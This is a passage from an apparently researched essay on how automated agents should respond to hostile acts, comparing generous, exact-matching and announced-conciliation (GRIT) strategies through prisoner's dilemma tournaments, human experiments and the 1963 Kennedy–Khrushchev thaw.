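Contrition is also limited when only one side practices it, because that side can repair only its own accidents. If a contrite player causes an accident against a tit-for-tat player, it accepts the reprisal and cooperation resumes. But if the tit-for-tat player causes the accident, the contrite player punishes it, the tit-for-tat player copies the punishment, and the two begin alternating reprisals. A generous player can end the reprisals no matter who caused the accident.

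### What the tournaments found

Much of the evidence on these strategies comes from computer tournaments in which every program plays every other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the first two around 1980, and tit for tat won both. Those tournaments had no errors, or noise, but later ones did. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) cites several simulations in which generous versions of tit for tat coped with noise better than the strict version. In one of these, a 1991 tournament by Bendor, Kramer and Stout, the successful programs generally cooperated more than their partners did, and tit for tat did rather poorly.

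*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov by adding noise to the programs from the second tournament. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) recounts that generous and contrite tit for tat both did well, while Pavlov did poorly. Generosity was highly effective when the other programs had not adapted to noise. Contrition was better when they had, because it restored cooperation quickly and could not be exploited. A program that has not adapted to noise will not make amends for its own accidents, which would explain why contrition works better when both sides practice it.

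*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers got the original code of all 63 programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Without noise, tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. When every move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65% and the ranking changed a great deal. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

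Borufsen's program won the noisy tournament while cooperating in 61% of its moves, less than the average program and less than tit for tat, which cooperated in 70%. That low rate is weak evidence against the view that generosity wins under noise, because a program can forgive what looks like an accident and still be hard on opponents who defect persistently. Borufsen's program does both. It mostly plays tit for tat, but it has ways of breaking out of alternating or mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the opponent seems random or very uncooperative.

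Omega tit for tat similarly keeps a count that rises when the two players seem stuck taking turns to defect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. When the count passes a threshold, the strategy cooperates to break the pattern and resets the count. It uses a second count to detect opponents that behave randomly or keep exploiting it, and defects against them for good. In a 50-program tournament modelled on Axelrod's, it was one of the two highest scorers, while tit for tat came fourteenth. It came third among 272 programs in a noiseless tournament that Knight and colleagues ran.

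Both programs return less than they received only when the recent record looks like an echo of an accident. This seems a better rule for software than forgiving at random, because an agent can easily keep such a record. The tournaments are weaker evidence for any exact ranking, because a program's score depends on which others enter. Knight and colleagues also caution that the noisy rerun is unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have allowed for errors if they had expected them.

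Generosity need not lower a strategy's score much when there is no noise. Knight and colleagues also combined the original programs with those from a later tournament and ran them without noise. Generous tit for tat, with a one-third chance of forgiving, came third with 2.819 points a round, and ordinary tit for tat came fourth with 2.812. But that field was highly cooperative, and Boerlijst and colleagues note that generous tit for tat does very poorly in a population of defectors, where tit for tat can establish itself.

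### Graded responses

Real provocations vary in size, so a game with only two moves can't represent the discount described earlier. Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players cooperate to any degree and studied strategies whose response is a linear function of the partner's last move. They found that the cooperative strategies able to resist defectors under noise are optimistic (they open with a high offer), generous (they always offer more cooperation than the partner last did), and uncompromising (they offer full cooperation only if the partner does).

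Suppose full cooperation means giving 10 units and a partner gives 6, which is 4 short. A generous strategy gives more than 6 in return, so its response multiplier is below 1, and an uncompromising strategy gives less than 10. A strategy with both features applies a proportional discount with no threshold, because a threshold would let small shortfalls go unanswered. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion to add a threshold to end a long series of ever-smaller replies. In that example both sides meant well, whereas Wahl and Nowak required their strategies to withstand defectors, who could exploit a threshold.

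In Wahl and Nowak's model, cooperation can emerge only if b(1 − p) is greater than c, where b is the benefit that cooperation gives the partner, c is its cost to the giver and p is the error rate. The error rate must therefore stay below 1 − c/b, which is 50% if the benefit is twice the cost and 20% if it is only 1.25 times the cost. In the two-move game with the same b and c, both limits on safe forgiveness are also 1 − c/b. When b is only slightly larger than c, there is little room for errors or for forgiving them. Meeting Wahl and Nowak's condition does not guarantee lasting cooperation, since the successful cooperators in their model tend to give way to even more cooperative strategies that defectors can then invade.

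### Experiments with people

Simulations cannot show whether people would take advantage of a generous partner, because the researcher chooses the strategies. To find out, Van Lange and colleagues had people play 53 rounds against a computer program they believed was another person, and analysed the results from 184 participants. In each round, both sides had 10 coins and chose how many to give away. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a full guilder to the other side, so each side earned more by keeping its coins, but both earned more if both gave than if both kept. The money was hypothetical, but higher earnings were supposed to improve a participant's chances in a raffle.

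The program opened by giving 6 coins. After that, it either returned what the participant had last given or added one coin, up to the maximum of 10. In the noisy conditions, the computer took 2 coins off an intended gift every sixth round, from the participant's gifts, the program's gifts or both in alternation. Participants knew that such changes could happen and saw when their own gift had changed, but could not tell when the other side's had. The table gives the average number of coins participants chose to give.

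| Partner's rule | No noise | Noise in both sides' gifts | Noise in the participant's gifts | Noise in the partner's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| One extra coin | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

Noise cut giving to the exact matcher by about a third but did not significantly change giving to the generous partner. Without noise, people gave more on average to the exact matcher than to the generous partner, but the difference was not significant. The generous partner's extra coin therefore countered the effect of noise but did not make people more cooperative in general.

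The generous partner also benefited modestly in the noisy conditions. On these averages, and before counting the coins lost to noise, it would have earned about 7.9 guilders a round, compared with about 7.5 for the exact matcher. Without noise, it would have earned a little less than the exact matcher, about 8.2 guilders compared with about 8.8. How much an agent should hold back therefore depends on how often it expects errors, and an agent with a very reliable channel to the other side may gain little from holding back.

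The extra coin works like subtracting a fixed amount from each reprisal. An accidental shortfall of 2 coins leads to a shortfall of 1 in return, and if the other side matches that, the next reply has no shortfall. The experiment tested only accidental shortfalls of 2 coins, and a single extra coin would take longer to repair a larger one.

After the game, participants rated their partner on qualities such as kindness and greed. Noise lowered the exact matcher's average rating from 5.04 to between 3.76 and 4.36, while the generous partner's stayed above 5.3. *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* (Klapwijk and Van Lange, 2009) followed this up with two studies using a parcel-delivery game. In the second, the partner gave exactly what it had received, somewhat more, or somewhat less. Noise damaged trust as well as cooperation, and generosity reduced the damage to both.

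Klapwijk and Van Lange offer two explanations, which they consider compatible. The first is that if most people roughly return what they get, a partner who gives a little extra raises cooperation again after each accident. The second is that giving more than one received is hard to interpret as anything but goodwill, so people are more willing to treat the next bad round as an accident. The first explanation would apply to any opponent that reciprocates, including a simple program, but the second requires an opponent that forms a view of its partner's intentions.

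People also choose to hold back when they know errors are common. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other for money. After every round, there was a seven-in-eight chance of another, and in the main conditions each intended move had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when the other player's had, as in a private accident.

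Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players cooperated in 63 to 77% of the rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42% in similar games without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leniency, and distinguish it from forgiveness, which is a return to cooperation after punishing. Forgiveness was less common, at 18 to 33% with errors and 6 to 28% without. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing. One of them was tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. If one move in eight goes wrong, a cooperative partner will defect by accident twice in a row in only one of every 64 pairs of rounds.

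The lenient strategies were also among the successful ones. Where cooperation was sustainable, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude from a companion study that the leniency came mainly from strategic thinking rather than concern for others. This supports the claim that players can serve their own interests by returning less than they received.

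But opponents can exploit leniency that follows a fixed rule. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent who defects every other round against tit for two tats is never punished and averages 4 points a round, while the lenient player averages 1.5. Generous tit for tat is safer if it forgives at a suitable rate, because the opponent cannot know which defections it will forgive. Some of the participants reported defecting at the start to take advantage of a lenient partner, or cooperating first and then defecting in the hope that the partner would blame the noise. When cooperating gave the partner only 1.5 times what it cost, players cooperated 32% of the time, and those who always defected earned the most.

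## The case for matching exactly

Some of the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment defected early to see how much their partner would let pass. Supporters of exact matching expect an agent with a fixed discount to meet many opponents like these, because software makes such tests easy to run. An opponent can send a small attack, measure the reply and repeat until it knows the rule. It can then predict the reply to an attack before launching it. If an attack of 10 units draws a reply of 7, the opponent knows it can do 10 units of damage and take only 7 in return.

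### What an opponent gains from a known discount

Whether a weaker reply still deters an attack depends on how much the attacker gains from the damage it does. Suppose a company gains 0.8 units of new business for every unit of damage it does to a competitor's service. It attacks once, doesn't answer the reply, and returns to peace. An attack of 10 units gains it 8. If the competitor matches exactly, the company loses 10 to the reply and ends up 2 units worse off. If the competitor replies with a multiplier of 0.7, the company loses only 7 and ends up 1 unit better off. The break-even multiplier is 0.8, so attacking becomes profitable once the reply is discounted by more than 20%.

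The table gives the attacker's profit under several rules.

| Defender's rule | Attack of 2 | Attack of 10 | Attack of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match exactly | −0.4 | −2 | −20 |
| Multiplier of 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| Match, minus 2 units | 1.6 | 0 | −18 |
| Match, ignoring attacks below 5 | 1.6 | −2 | −20 |
| Match, with a cap of 50 | −0.4 | −2 | 30 |

Under a proportional discount, the attacker's profit grows with the size of the attack. A threshold or a fixed subtraction makes frequent small attacks profitable, and a cap makes a single very large attack profitable. Forgiving 30% of attacks at random gives the attacker the same average profit as a 30% discount.

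But a multiplier of 1 isn't special in this calculation. The attacker comes out ahead whenever its gain per unit of damage exceeds the multiplier, so the multiplier needed for deterrence depends on the payoffs, as the safe limit on forgiving does. A 60% discount still deters an attacker that gains only 0.3 units per unit of damage, but even exact matching doesn't deter one that gains 1.2. Deterrence is weaker still when some attacks go undetected. If the defender traces only four attacks in five and matches exactly, the attacker loses 8 on average for an attack of 10, so an attack that gains 8 breaks even. Deterrence alone can therefore favour replying with more than was received, which is dangerous if both sides do it.

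Matching exactly matters against an opponent that wants to come out ahead. If it attacks with 10 and the reply is 7, it ends up 3 units better off than its victim, so any discount makes attacking worthwhile for a rival that cares only about the gap. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) describes "fair" strategies for games with graded moves, which keep the two players' long-run payoffs equal whatever the opponent does. A generous strategy gives up that guarantee. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, students played 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, some with a bonus for finishing ahead of their partner. The bonus made it harder for partners to discipline a player who was taking an unequal share.

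### Recognition, verification and speed

A rule can deter only opponents who recognise it. A reply of 10 to an attack of 10 is easy to interpret, while a reply of 7 could come from deliberate restraint, a weak weapon or a poor sensor. An outside auditor could also check an exact matcher by comparing the sizes of the blows in its log. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because both sides must first agree on what counts as equal, and the people pressing each other's fingers failed to do so even with a simple force.

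Matching also means returning restraint, which people do less readily than they retaliate. *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it* reports an experiment in which group members drew on a shared resource. Participants raised their own use 57% of the time when others overused the resource, but cut back only 36% of the time when they had used more than others. Groups that retaliated more and cut back less earned less. An auditor would therefore need to check that an agent de-escalates as promptly as it retaliates.

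Supporters of matching often cite tit for tat's victories in Axelrod's tournaments. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament and concluded that the result depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the measure of success.

There is better evidence for replying quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, people played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their move at any moment. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases. When the minute had only eight decision points, people cooperated less than half as much, and in one-shot games they hardly cooperated at all. A fast reply leaves a defector little time to profit, so an enforced delay weakens deterrence even if the reply is a full match. But the players' moves always went through as chosen, so the experiment did not test what fast matching does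 after an accident.

### A direct test of different retaliation levels

Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976) varied the size of the retaliation in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*. Sixty women played a modified prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. At first they threatened to take 10 points from the opponent if it did not cooperate. When a participant carried out the threat, the opponent retaliated with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points (response multipliers of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2). After the first such exchange, the opponent began sending honest promises to cooperate.

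In the first block of promises, participants who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had faced retaliation of 5 or 20 points. The advantage then faded. Lindskold and colleagues suggest this was because the opponent never punished anyone for exploiting its promises. A supporter of matching could accept that explanation, since the opponent had stopped matching by then.

The opponent that did not retaliate was not significantly less effective than the one that retaliated equally. With an average of 15 people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the results show no sign that not retaliating does worst, as the price-list argument predicts. Perhaps people can readily interpret an equal reply or a refusal to fight, but not half a reply, which would be a reason to avoid moderately reduced retaliation in particular. But the experiment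 measured how people responded to promises after one exchange of penalties, not whether they attacked again, so it is only indirect evidence about deterrence.

### Which response is evolutionarily stable

A designer might also ask whether a rule would survive if others could copy, modify or exploit it. Biologists study this with populations in which high-scoring strategies spread and new variants keep appearing. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare variant can do better once everyone else uses it. André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, applied this idea to a repeated game in which each player chooses how much to give the other.

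A player's response slope is the extra amount it gives for each extra unit its partner gives. If the slope is 0.8, a partner that withholds one unit gets 0.8 units less in return. Two players with the same rule settle at some level of giving. Let b be the benefit to the receiver of one more unit at that level, and c the loss to the giver. A player that gives one unit less saves c but loses slope × b because its partner also gives less. Neither player gains from a small change when slope × b = c.

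Many combinations satisfy that equation. In André and Day's simulations, a gift of u adds 2u to the receiver's payoff and subtracts u² from the giver's, so b is 2, c is 2u, and the equation reduces to u = slope. Players with a slope of 0.5 settle at gifts of 0.5 and earn 0.75 each. Players with a slope of 1 settle at gifts of 1 and earn 1 each, the most they can earn by giving equally.

A slope below 1 is vulnerable to variants that respond more strongly and give slightly more. Such a variant loses almost nothing against the existing players and gains when it meets its own kind, so it can spread. Only a slope of exactly 1 prevents this, which makes exact matching the only stable response in the model. It also leads to the most profitable level of giving.

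Wahl and Nowak's simulations of a similar game had favoured generous strategies. André and Day think this is because random variation almost never produces a slope of exactly 1, which exact matching requires. In their own simulations, they inserted the exact matcher by hand in 1% of mutations. Having to insert it seems a minor objection for software, because a designer can write the rule directly.

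The model's assumptions are a bigger limitation. It assumes that players interact for so long that the early rounds hardly count, that they always reach a stable agreement, and that they look back only one round. The main result also assumes no errors. When there are errors, exact matching doesn't bring players back to the best level of giving, so mistakes accumulate and the level drifts. André and Day say that a rule can stop the drift only by returning more than it received when giving is too low, which lets determined defectors exploit it.

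They also describe a rule that matches in the long run but damps in the short run. Each player reacts to the gap between its own last move and its partner's, as in one version of Richardson's model, and closes a fixed fraction of it. An agent that applied this rule to hostility with a fraction of one fifth would answer a single attack of 10 units with 2 units, then 1.6, then 1.28, and so on. If the attacker stays peaceful and accepts these replies, they add up to 10, the size of the original attack.

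Two agents that adjust slowly also recover from an accident better than two exact matchers. After a private accident of 10, they settle at 1 unit of hostility each per round, compared with an average of 5 each for exact matchers. This requires the agent that had the accident to continue from what it intended rather than what it did. The remaining unit never fades without a small discount or threshold. Slow adjustment also delays the response to a real attack. Against an opponent that attacks with 10 every round, the third reply is only 4.9, and an attacker that disappears after one strike avoids most of the retaliation.

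Another analysis of this kind of game, *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, finds that a generous strategy earns the highest possible payoff against its own type, with or without noise, because generosity raises contributions to the most efficient level. However, uncooperative strategies can always invade the population once it has settled. In simulations, the outcome ranged from a stable mix of cooperative strategies to the complete collapse of cooperation, depending on how much new variants differed from old ones. A company that controls both agents could safely take the higher payoff, but one whose agent deals with strangers would have to plan for uncooperative strategies.

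### Extortion and generosity

An opponent could exploit restraint without attacking every time. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies, which cooperate just often enough that the other player does best by always cooperating. The extortionate player still gets a larger share of the gains. One such strategy keeps its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at three times the other player's. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns about 3.73 points a round against a fully cooperative opponent, who earns 1.91.

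Extortion wins individual matches but does badly in evolving populations, because two extortioners end up defecting against each other. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous strategies replace extortion in all but very small populations. These strategies cooperate fully with cooperators and punish defection so mildly that they lose more than their opponents when cooperation breaks down. In one set of simulations, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most durable generous strategies than chance would predict.

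This is a good reply to the claim that restraint cannot survive, but it supports only limited generosity. In a large population, a generous strategy of this kind resists replacement only if the opponent loses at least half as much as the generous player does. Tit for tat, under which both lose equally, does not pass Stewart and Plotkin's test. Neither does generous tit for tat at its maximum safe rate of forgiving, under which the opponent loses nothing. In a population of N players, the minimum ratio of the opponent's loss to the generous player's is (N + 1)/(2N − 1), which is 0.58 for ten players and 0.8 for three. For two players it is 1, which leaves no room for generosity, so the case for restraint is weakest when two rivals face only each other.

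Two further results suggest that exploiters can do well. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, as attackers and defenders of computer networks often do. Stewart and Plotkin themselves later found that selfish strategies can do better when the game allows more flexibility, according to *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014).

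Exploitative strategies can also choose whom to exploit. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament of 204 strategies. One purely extortionate strategy won 85% of its matches but came 200th, with 1.82 points a turn. Tit for tat won none and came 69th, with 2.64, and a generous strategy of Stewart and Plotkin's type came 31st, with 2.72. Machine learning had produced the top scorers, which extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. An agent that always retaliates with less than it receives might well look weak to such an opponent.

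People's reactions depend on what they think they are playing. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds against a program without being told it was one. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds with an extortionate program and 68% with a generous one. The extortionate programs outscored their human partners but earned less than the generous programs did, about 19 to 21 euro cents a round compared with about 24. Students gave up some of their own earnings to punish extortion.

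Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated this with 256 students, telling some that their opponent was a program and extending some games to 500 rounds. When students were told and played the longer games, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally with the two, in 68% and 65% of rounds respectively. The generous program still earned more when students were not told, and the two programs earned about the same when students were told but played the shorter games.

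This is the strongest evidence from human subjects against a discount, because automated agents will often deal at length with opponents who know they are programs. It does not show that exact matching is best, since Wang and colleagues did not test it. Their generous program was also very lenient. When cooperation broke down, students lost only a third as much as the program did. Stewart and Plotkin require at least half, although their minimum assumes somewhat different payoffs. A stricter generous program might have lost less.

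Extortion doesn't always work between people either. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players try it but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In Payne's simulated crises, a restrained language model lost its games.

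### Withdrawing, hiding or narrowing the discount

A discount can be temporary. Suppose an agent returns 70% of the first three attacks from any opponent and matches exactly after that. The company that gains 8 from an attack of 10 makes a profit of 1 on each of the first three and loses 2 on every later one, so it does best to stop after three. This limits the owner's losses, unless the attacker can return under a new identity and get the discount again.

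Spiteful tit for tat, the harshest version, plays tit for tat until the opponent defects twice in a row, then defects forever. It was among the higher scorers at 5% noise in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). It also had the second-best median rank across the 5,661 noisy tournaments in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020). But the error rate in those tournaments went as high as 50%, at which moves are random, and a strategy that always defects also made the top 15. The published version of the study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), concentrates on error rates up to 10% and recommends generosity under noise.

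Permanent withdrawal is also risky between two well-meaning agents. After an accident, two Spiteful players alternate defections, as two tit-for-tat players do, but if a later accident leads to mutual defection, they never leave it. With a 1% error rate, they reach mutual defection after about 200 rounds on average, or just over three minutes for programs that act every second.

Gradual, a strategy that Glynatsi and colleagues describe, punishes each new defection with a longer run of defections, then cooperates for two rounds to let the conflict subside. It also counts accidental defections, so over a long relationship it would punish honest mistakes more and more severely. An agent using this idea should probably stop counting old defections after a while.

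Memory can also make full retaliation safer. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) looked for strategies that restore cooperation after an error but never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. No strategy that remembers only the last round can do both. Among strategies that remember three rounds, they singled out CAPRI, which punishes a defection once and accepts one punishment for its own accidental defection. It also accepts any offer to end mutual defection, and defects in all situations its other rules do not cover.

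CAPRI retaliates in full, yet when two CAPRI players meet, an accidental defection leads to only one reprisal. This weakens the claim that agents must retaliate with less than they receive to cope with noise. As with contrition, however, the quick recovery depends on the other side accepting its punishment, and Murase and Baek's guarantees do not cover false alarms.

An agent's owner could instead keep the discount private, but an opponent able to experiment would eventually infer the rule from the agent's replies. Varying the discount at random makes the next reply harder to predict, but it doesn't hide the average, which matters most to a frequent attacker. Secrecy also prevents the other side from verifying that the agent is restrained, and an opponent left to work out the rule may not learn that it would do better by keeping the peace. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish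 optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) proves that a self-interested learner does not always reach the best outcome for both players, even against a fixed strategy that ties their payoffs together.

Applying the discount only to ambiguous acts seems more promising. DBS, a strategy Au and Nau wrote for the 2005 tournament, does something similar. It learns how the opponent usually behaves and treats a departure from that pattern as noise unless it persists. DBS had the highest median score in the 2017 study's tournaments at 5% noise. In Glynatsi and colleagues' data, it won at least half of the tournaments it entered for error rates up to 10%.

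Responding less harshly to ambiguous acts gives attackers a reason to make their attacks look like accidents. If an agent matches clear attacks but returns only half of ambiguous ones, the company that loses 2 units on an open attack of 10 gains 3 on a disguised one. Disguise is worthwhile if it costs less than 3 units. A designer could lower the discount on ambiguous acts to 20%, so that this attacker only breaks even, but an innocent neighbour would then receive back 80% of the damage from an honest mistake.

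## The case for announced conciliatory steps

Exact matching and discounts are both rules for replying, so neither can reduce a conflict much further than the other side allows. Suppose the agents of companies A and B each interrupt the other's service for 50 minutes a day. If A's agent starts replying with 0.8 times what it receives while B's stays at 50, A's attacks fall to 40 minutes and stay there. B's owners see only that the attacks have weakened, which could mean that A wants peace or that it is running out of resources.

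In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed another way to de-escalate. One side starts alone with small steps that it announces beforehand, and takes larger ones if the other side responds. Osgood called the strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Its aim was to end what *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, calls a waiting game, in which each side does nothing and tries to force the other to make concessions.

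### How GRIT works

Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, models GRIT on deliberate escalation. A state that deliberately escalates takes gradual steps on its own initiative, and each step pushes the opponent to take one too. GRIT keeps this structure but uses steps meant to reduce tension.

The side that takes the first step must keep its ability to retaliate. It declares a general policy of reducing tension, announces a specific step in advance, and invites the other side to reciprocate in whatever form it likes. Osgood warns against prescribing the form and size of the response, because a demand implies a threat. The 1965 article *Unilateral Initiatives* is stricter and counts a step as genuine only if it comes with no demand for reciprocation.

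Each step then goes ahead on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. It should be unambiguous and easy to verify. The steps should vary in kind and place, to avoid weakening any one area too much and to give the other side more ways to respond. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, steps of about the same risk continue for a considerable period.

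The table shows this for A's agent, which starts at 50 minutes a day and first announces a cut of 2 minutes. Whenever B's agent answers with a comparable cut, A's agent makes its next cut 2 minutes larger.

| Steps taken | A's daily attacks if B answers every step | A's daily attacks if B stays at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 44 | 46 |
| 3 | 38 | 44 |
| 4 | 30 | 42 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 8 | 38 |

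Five unanswered steps bring A down to 40 minutes, which a multiplier of 0.8 reaches at once. Twenty more steps would end A's attacks. Osgood doesn't say how many steps to take before stopping, so a designer would have to choose a number.

It is less clear how the side using GRIT should answer an attack during de-escalation. Osgood thought that threats and promises destroy each other's credibility, and wanted a complete change of policy at the start. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes GRIT as answering both hostility and conciliation in kind. This protects against exploitation, but an accident could then start a new series of reprisals. An agent using GRIT would therefore still need a damping rule for its replies.

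Generous tit for tat can also break out of mutual defection, but it cooperates without warning and may go back to punishing in the next round. An opponent that treats any departure from the usual pattern as noise, as Au and Nau's program does, would ignore a single unexplained act of cooperation. It would be less likely to ignore a series of cooperative acts made on announced dates.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates alone gets 0 points instead of the 1 from mutual defection. Over ten unanswered rounds it loses 10 points, which five rounds of mutual cooperation would recover. But the other player gets 5 points in each unanswered round and would get only 3 by reciprocating, so it has no selfish reason to respond unless it expects the concessions to stop or a reprisal to follow. This is a serious objection to Osgood's rule of continuing regardless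 of the response, and keeping the steps small only partly answers it.

### Laboratory evidence

In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent that the players believed was one person. The opponent followed one of four programmes, each faced by about eight groups and eight individuals. Under GRIT, it stated its general intent, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited. Under the competitive programme, it used its announcements to deceive. Under the third, it played tit for tat without sending messages, and under the fourth, it cooperated half the time.

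GRIT drew more cooperation than any other strategy, from groups as well as individuals. The result for groups is useful because companies and governments often decide as groups, and earlier research had found that groups try to influence others in less conciliatory ways than individuals do. The failure of the deceptive opponent suggests that announcements help only if they are true. But the tit-for-tat opponent sent no messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of GRIT's messages from the effect of its moves. Tit for tat with honest announcements might have done as well.

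In the last ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated every time and announced nothing, and GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end. Steady cooperation may eventually win people over, even after deception, and GRIT may only speed this up. That would still help if every round of hostility does damage. Alternatively, GRIT's effect may have worn off once the announcements stopped. If so, an agent would need to keep announcing its steps for longer than the GRIT opponent did in this experiment.

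A conciliator may also do better after showing that it can retaliate. In a 1976 experiment by Lindskold and colleagues, however, the advantage of equal retaliation soon faded.

### The Kennedy–Khrushchev exchange of 1963

Supporters of GRIT most often cite the thaw between the United States and the Soviet Union eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy praised Soviet accomplishments and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did.

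According to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014), the Soviet Union turned off its radio jammers so that people could hear the speech. The next day it dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States responded by dropping its objection to full status for the Hungarian delegation at the UN. By Osgood's account, Premier Khrushchev welcomed the American initiative on 15 June and announced a halt to strategic bomber production. On 20 June the Soviet Union accepted a direct communications link that the United States had proposed the year before.

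Talks on a test ban opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the two countries and Britain signed a treaty 21 days later. According to Russia Matters, in the following months both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe. The two sides did not negotiate any of these steps in detail.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argues in *The Kennedy Experiment*, as quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, that the exchange stalled that autumn partly because it was succeeding. Western hopes had risen higher than the administration wanted, West Germany was objecting and an election year was near. The Soviet Union had also begun making its own offers, and Washington had to respond to them or spoil the mood. An agent that automatically reciprocated concessions could likewise give away more than its owner intended, so it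 would need a limit on its concessions as well as on its attacks.

The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* concludes that the strategy worked for Kennedy. The order of events fits that view, but there were other causes. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) credits the missile crisis, which had shaken the leaders on both sides, with first pushing them toward nuclear arms control. It also notes that Kennedy used the speech to announce that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to begin test ban talks. The three leaders had therefore decided to negotiate before Kennedy took the step that supposedly prompted the talks.

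The National Security Archive (2003) also links the treaty to worry about radioactive fallout and places it after years of work on a comprehensive ban. According to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which draws on interviews with diplomats, the decisive change came in July, when Khrushchev accepted a ban that still allowed underground tests. Western governments had long preferred this to a comprehensive ban, so his concession may have owed more to terms already on the table than to Kennedy's gesture. Relations with China may also have played a part. The treaty deepened the split between Moscow and Beijing, and Wang (2020) examines whether the United States pursued it partly for that purpose.

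No one has shown that Kennedy knowingly followed Osgood's plan. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said many years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind after the speech. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood, 2021) points out that Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book, including a copy sent by a member of the public, but this shows only that the book reached the White House. An unplanned exchange can still work in the way Osgood described. The small steps over Yemen and Hungary are probably better evidence of this than the treaty, since there were fewer other reasons to take them.

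### Steps that went unanswered

Some conciliatory efforts have failed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955, under which each superpower would have let the other fly over its territory. The Soviet Union rejected it two weeks later. This is weak evidence against GRIT, because Eisenhower proposed an exchange instead of acting unilaterally. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a closer test. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958 on condition that the United States and Britain did the same, and the moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. It collapsed under pressure on both sides to resume testing.

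Mikhail Gorbachev followed much of Osgood's procedure in 1985. On 28 July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. The United States kept testing. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, compares this case with the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the nuclear withdrawals that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991.

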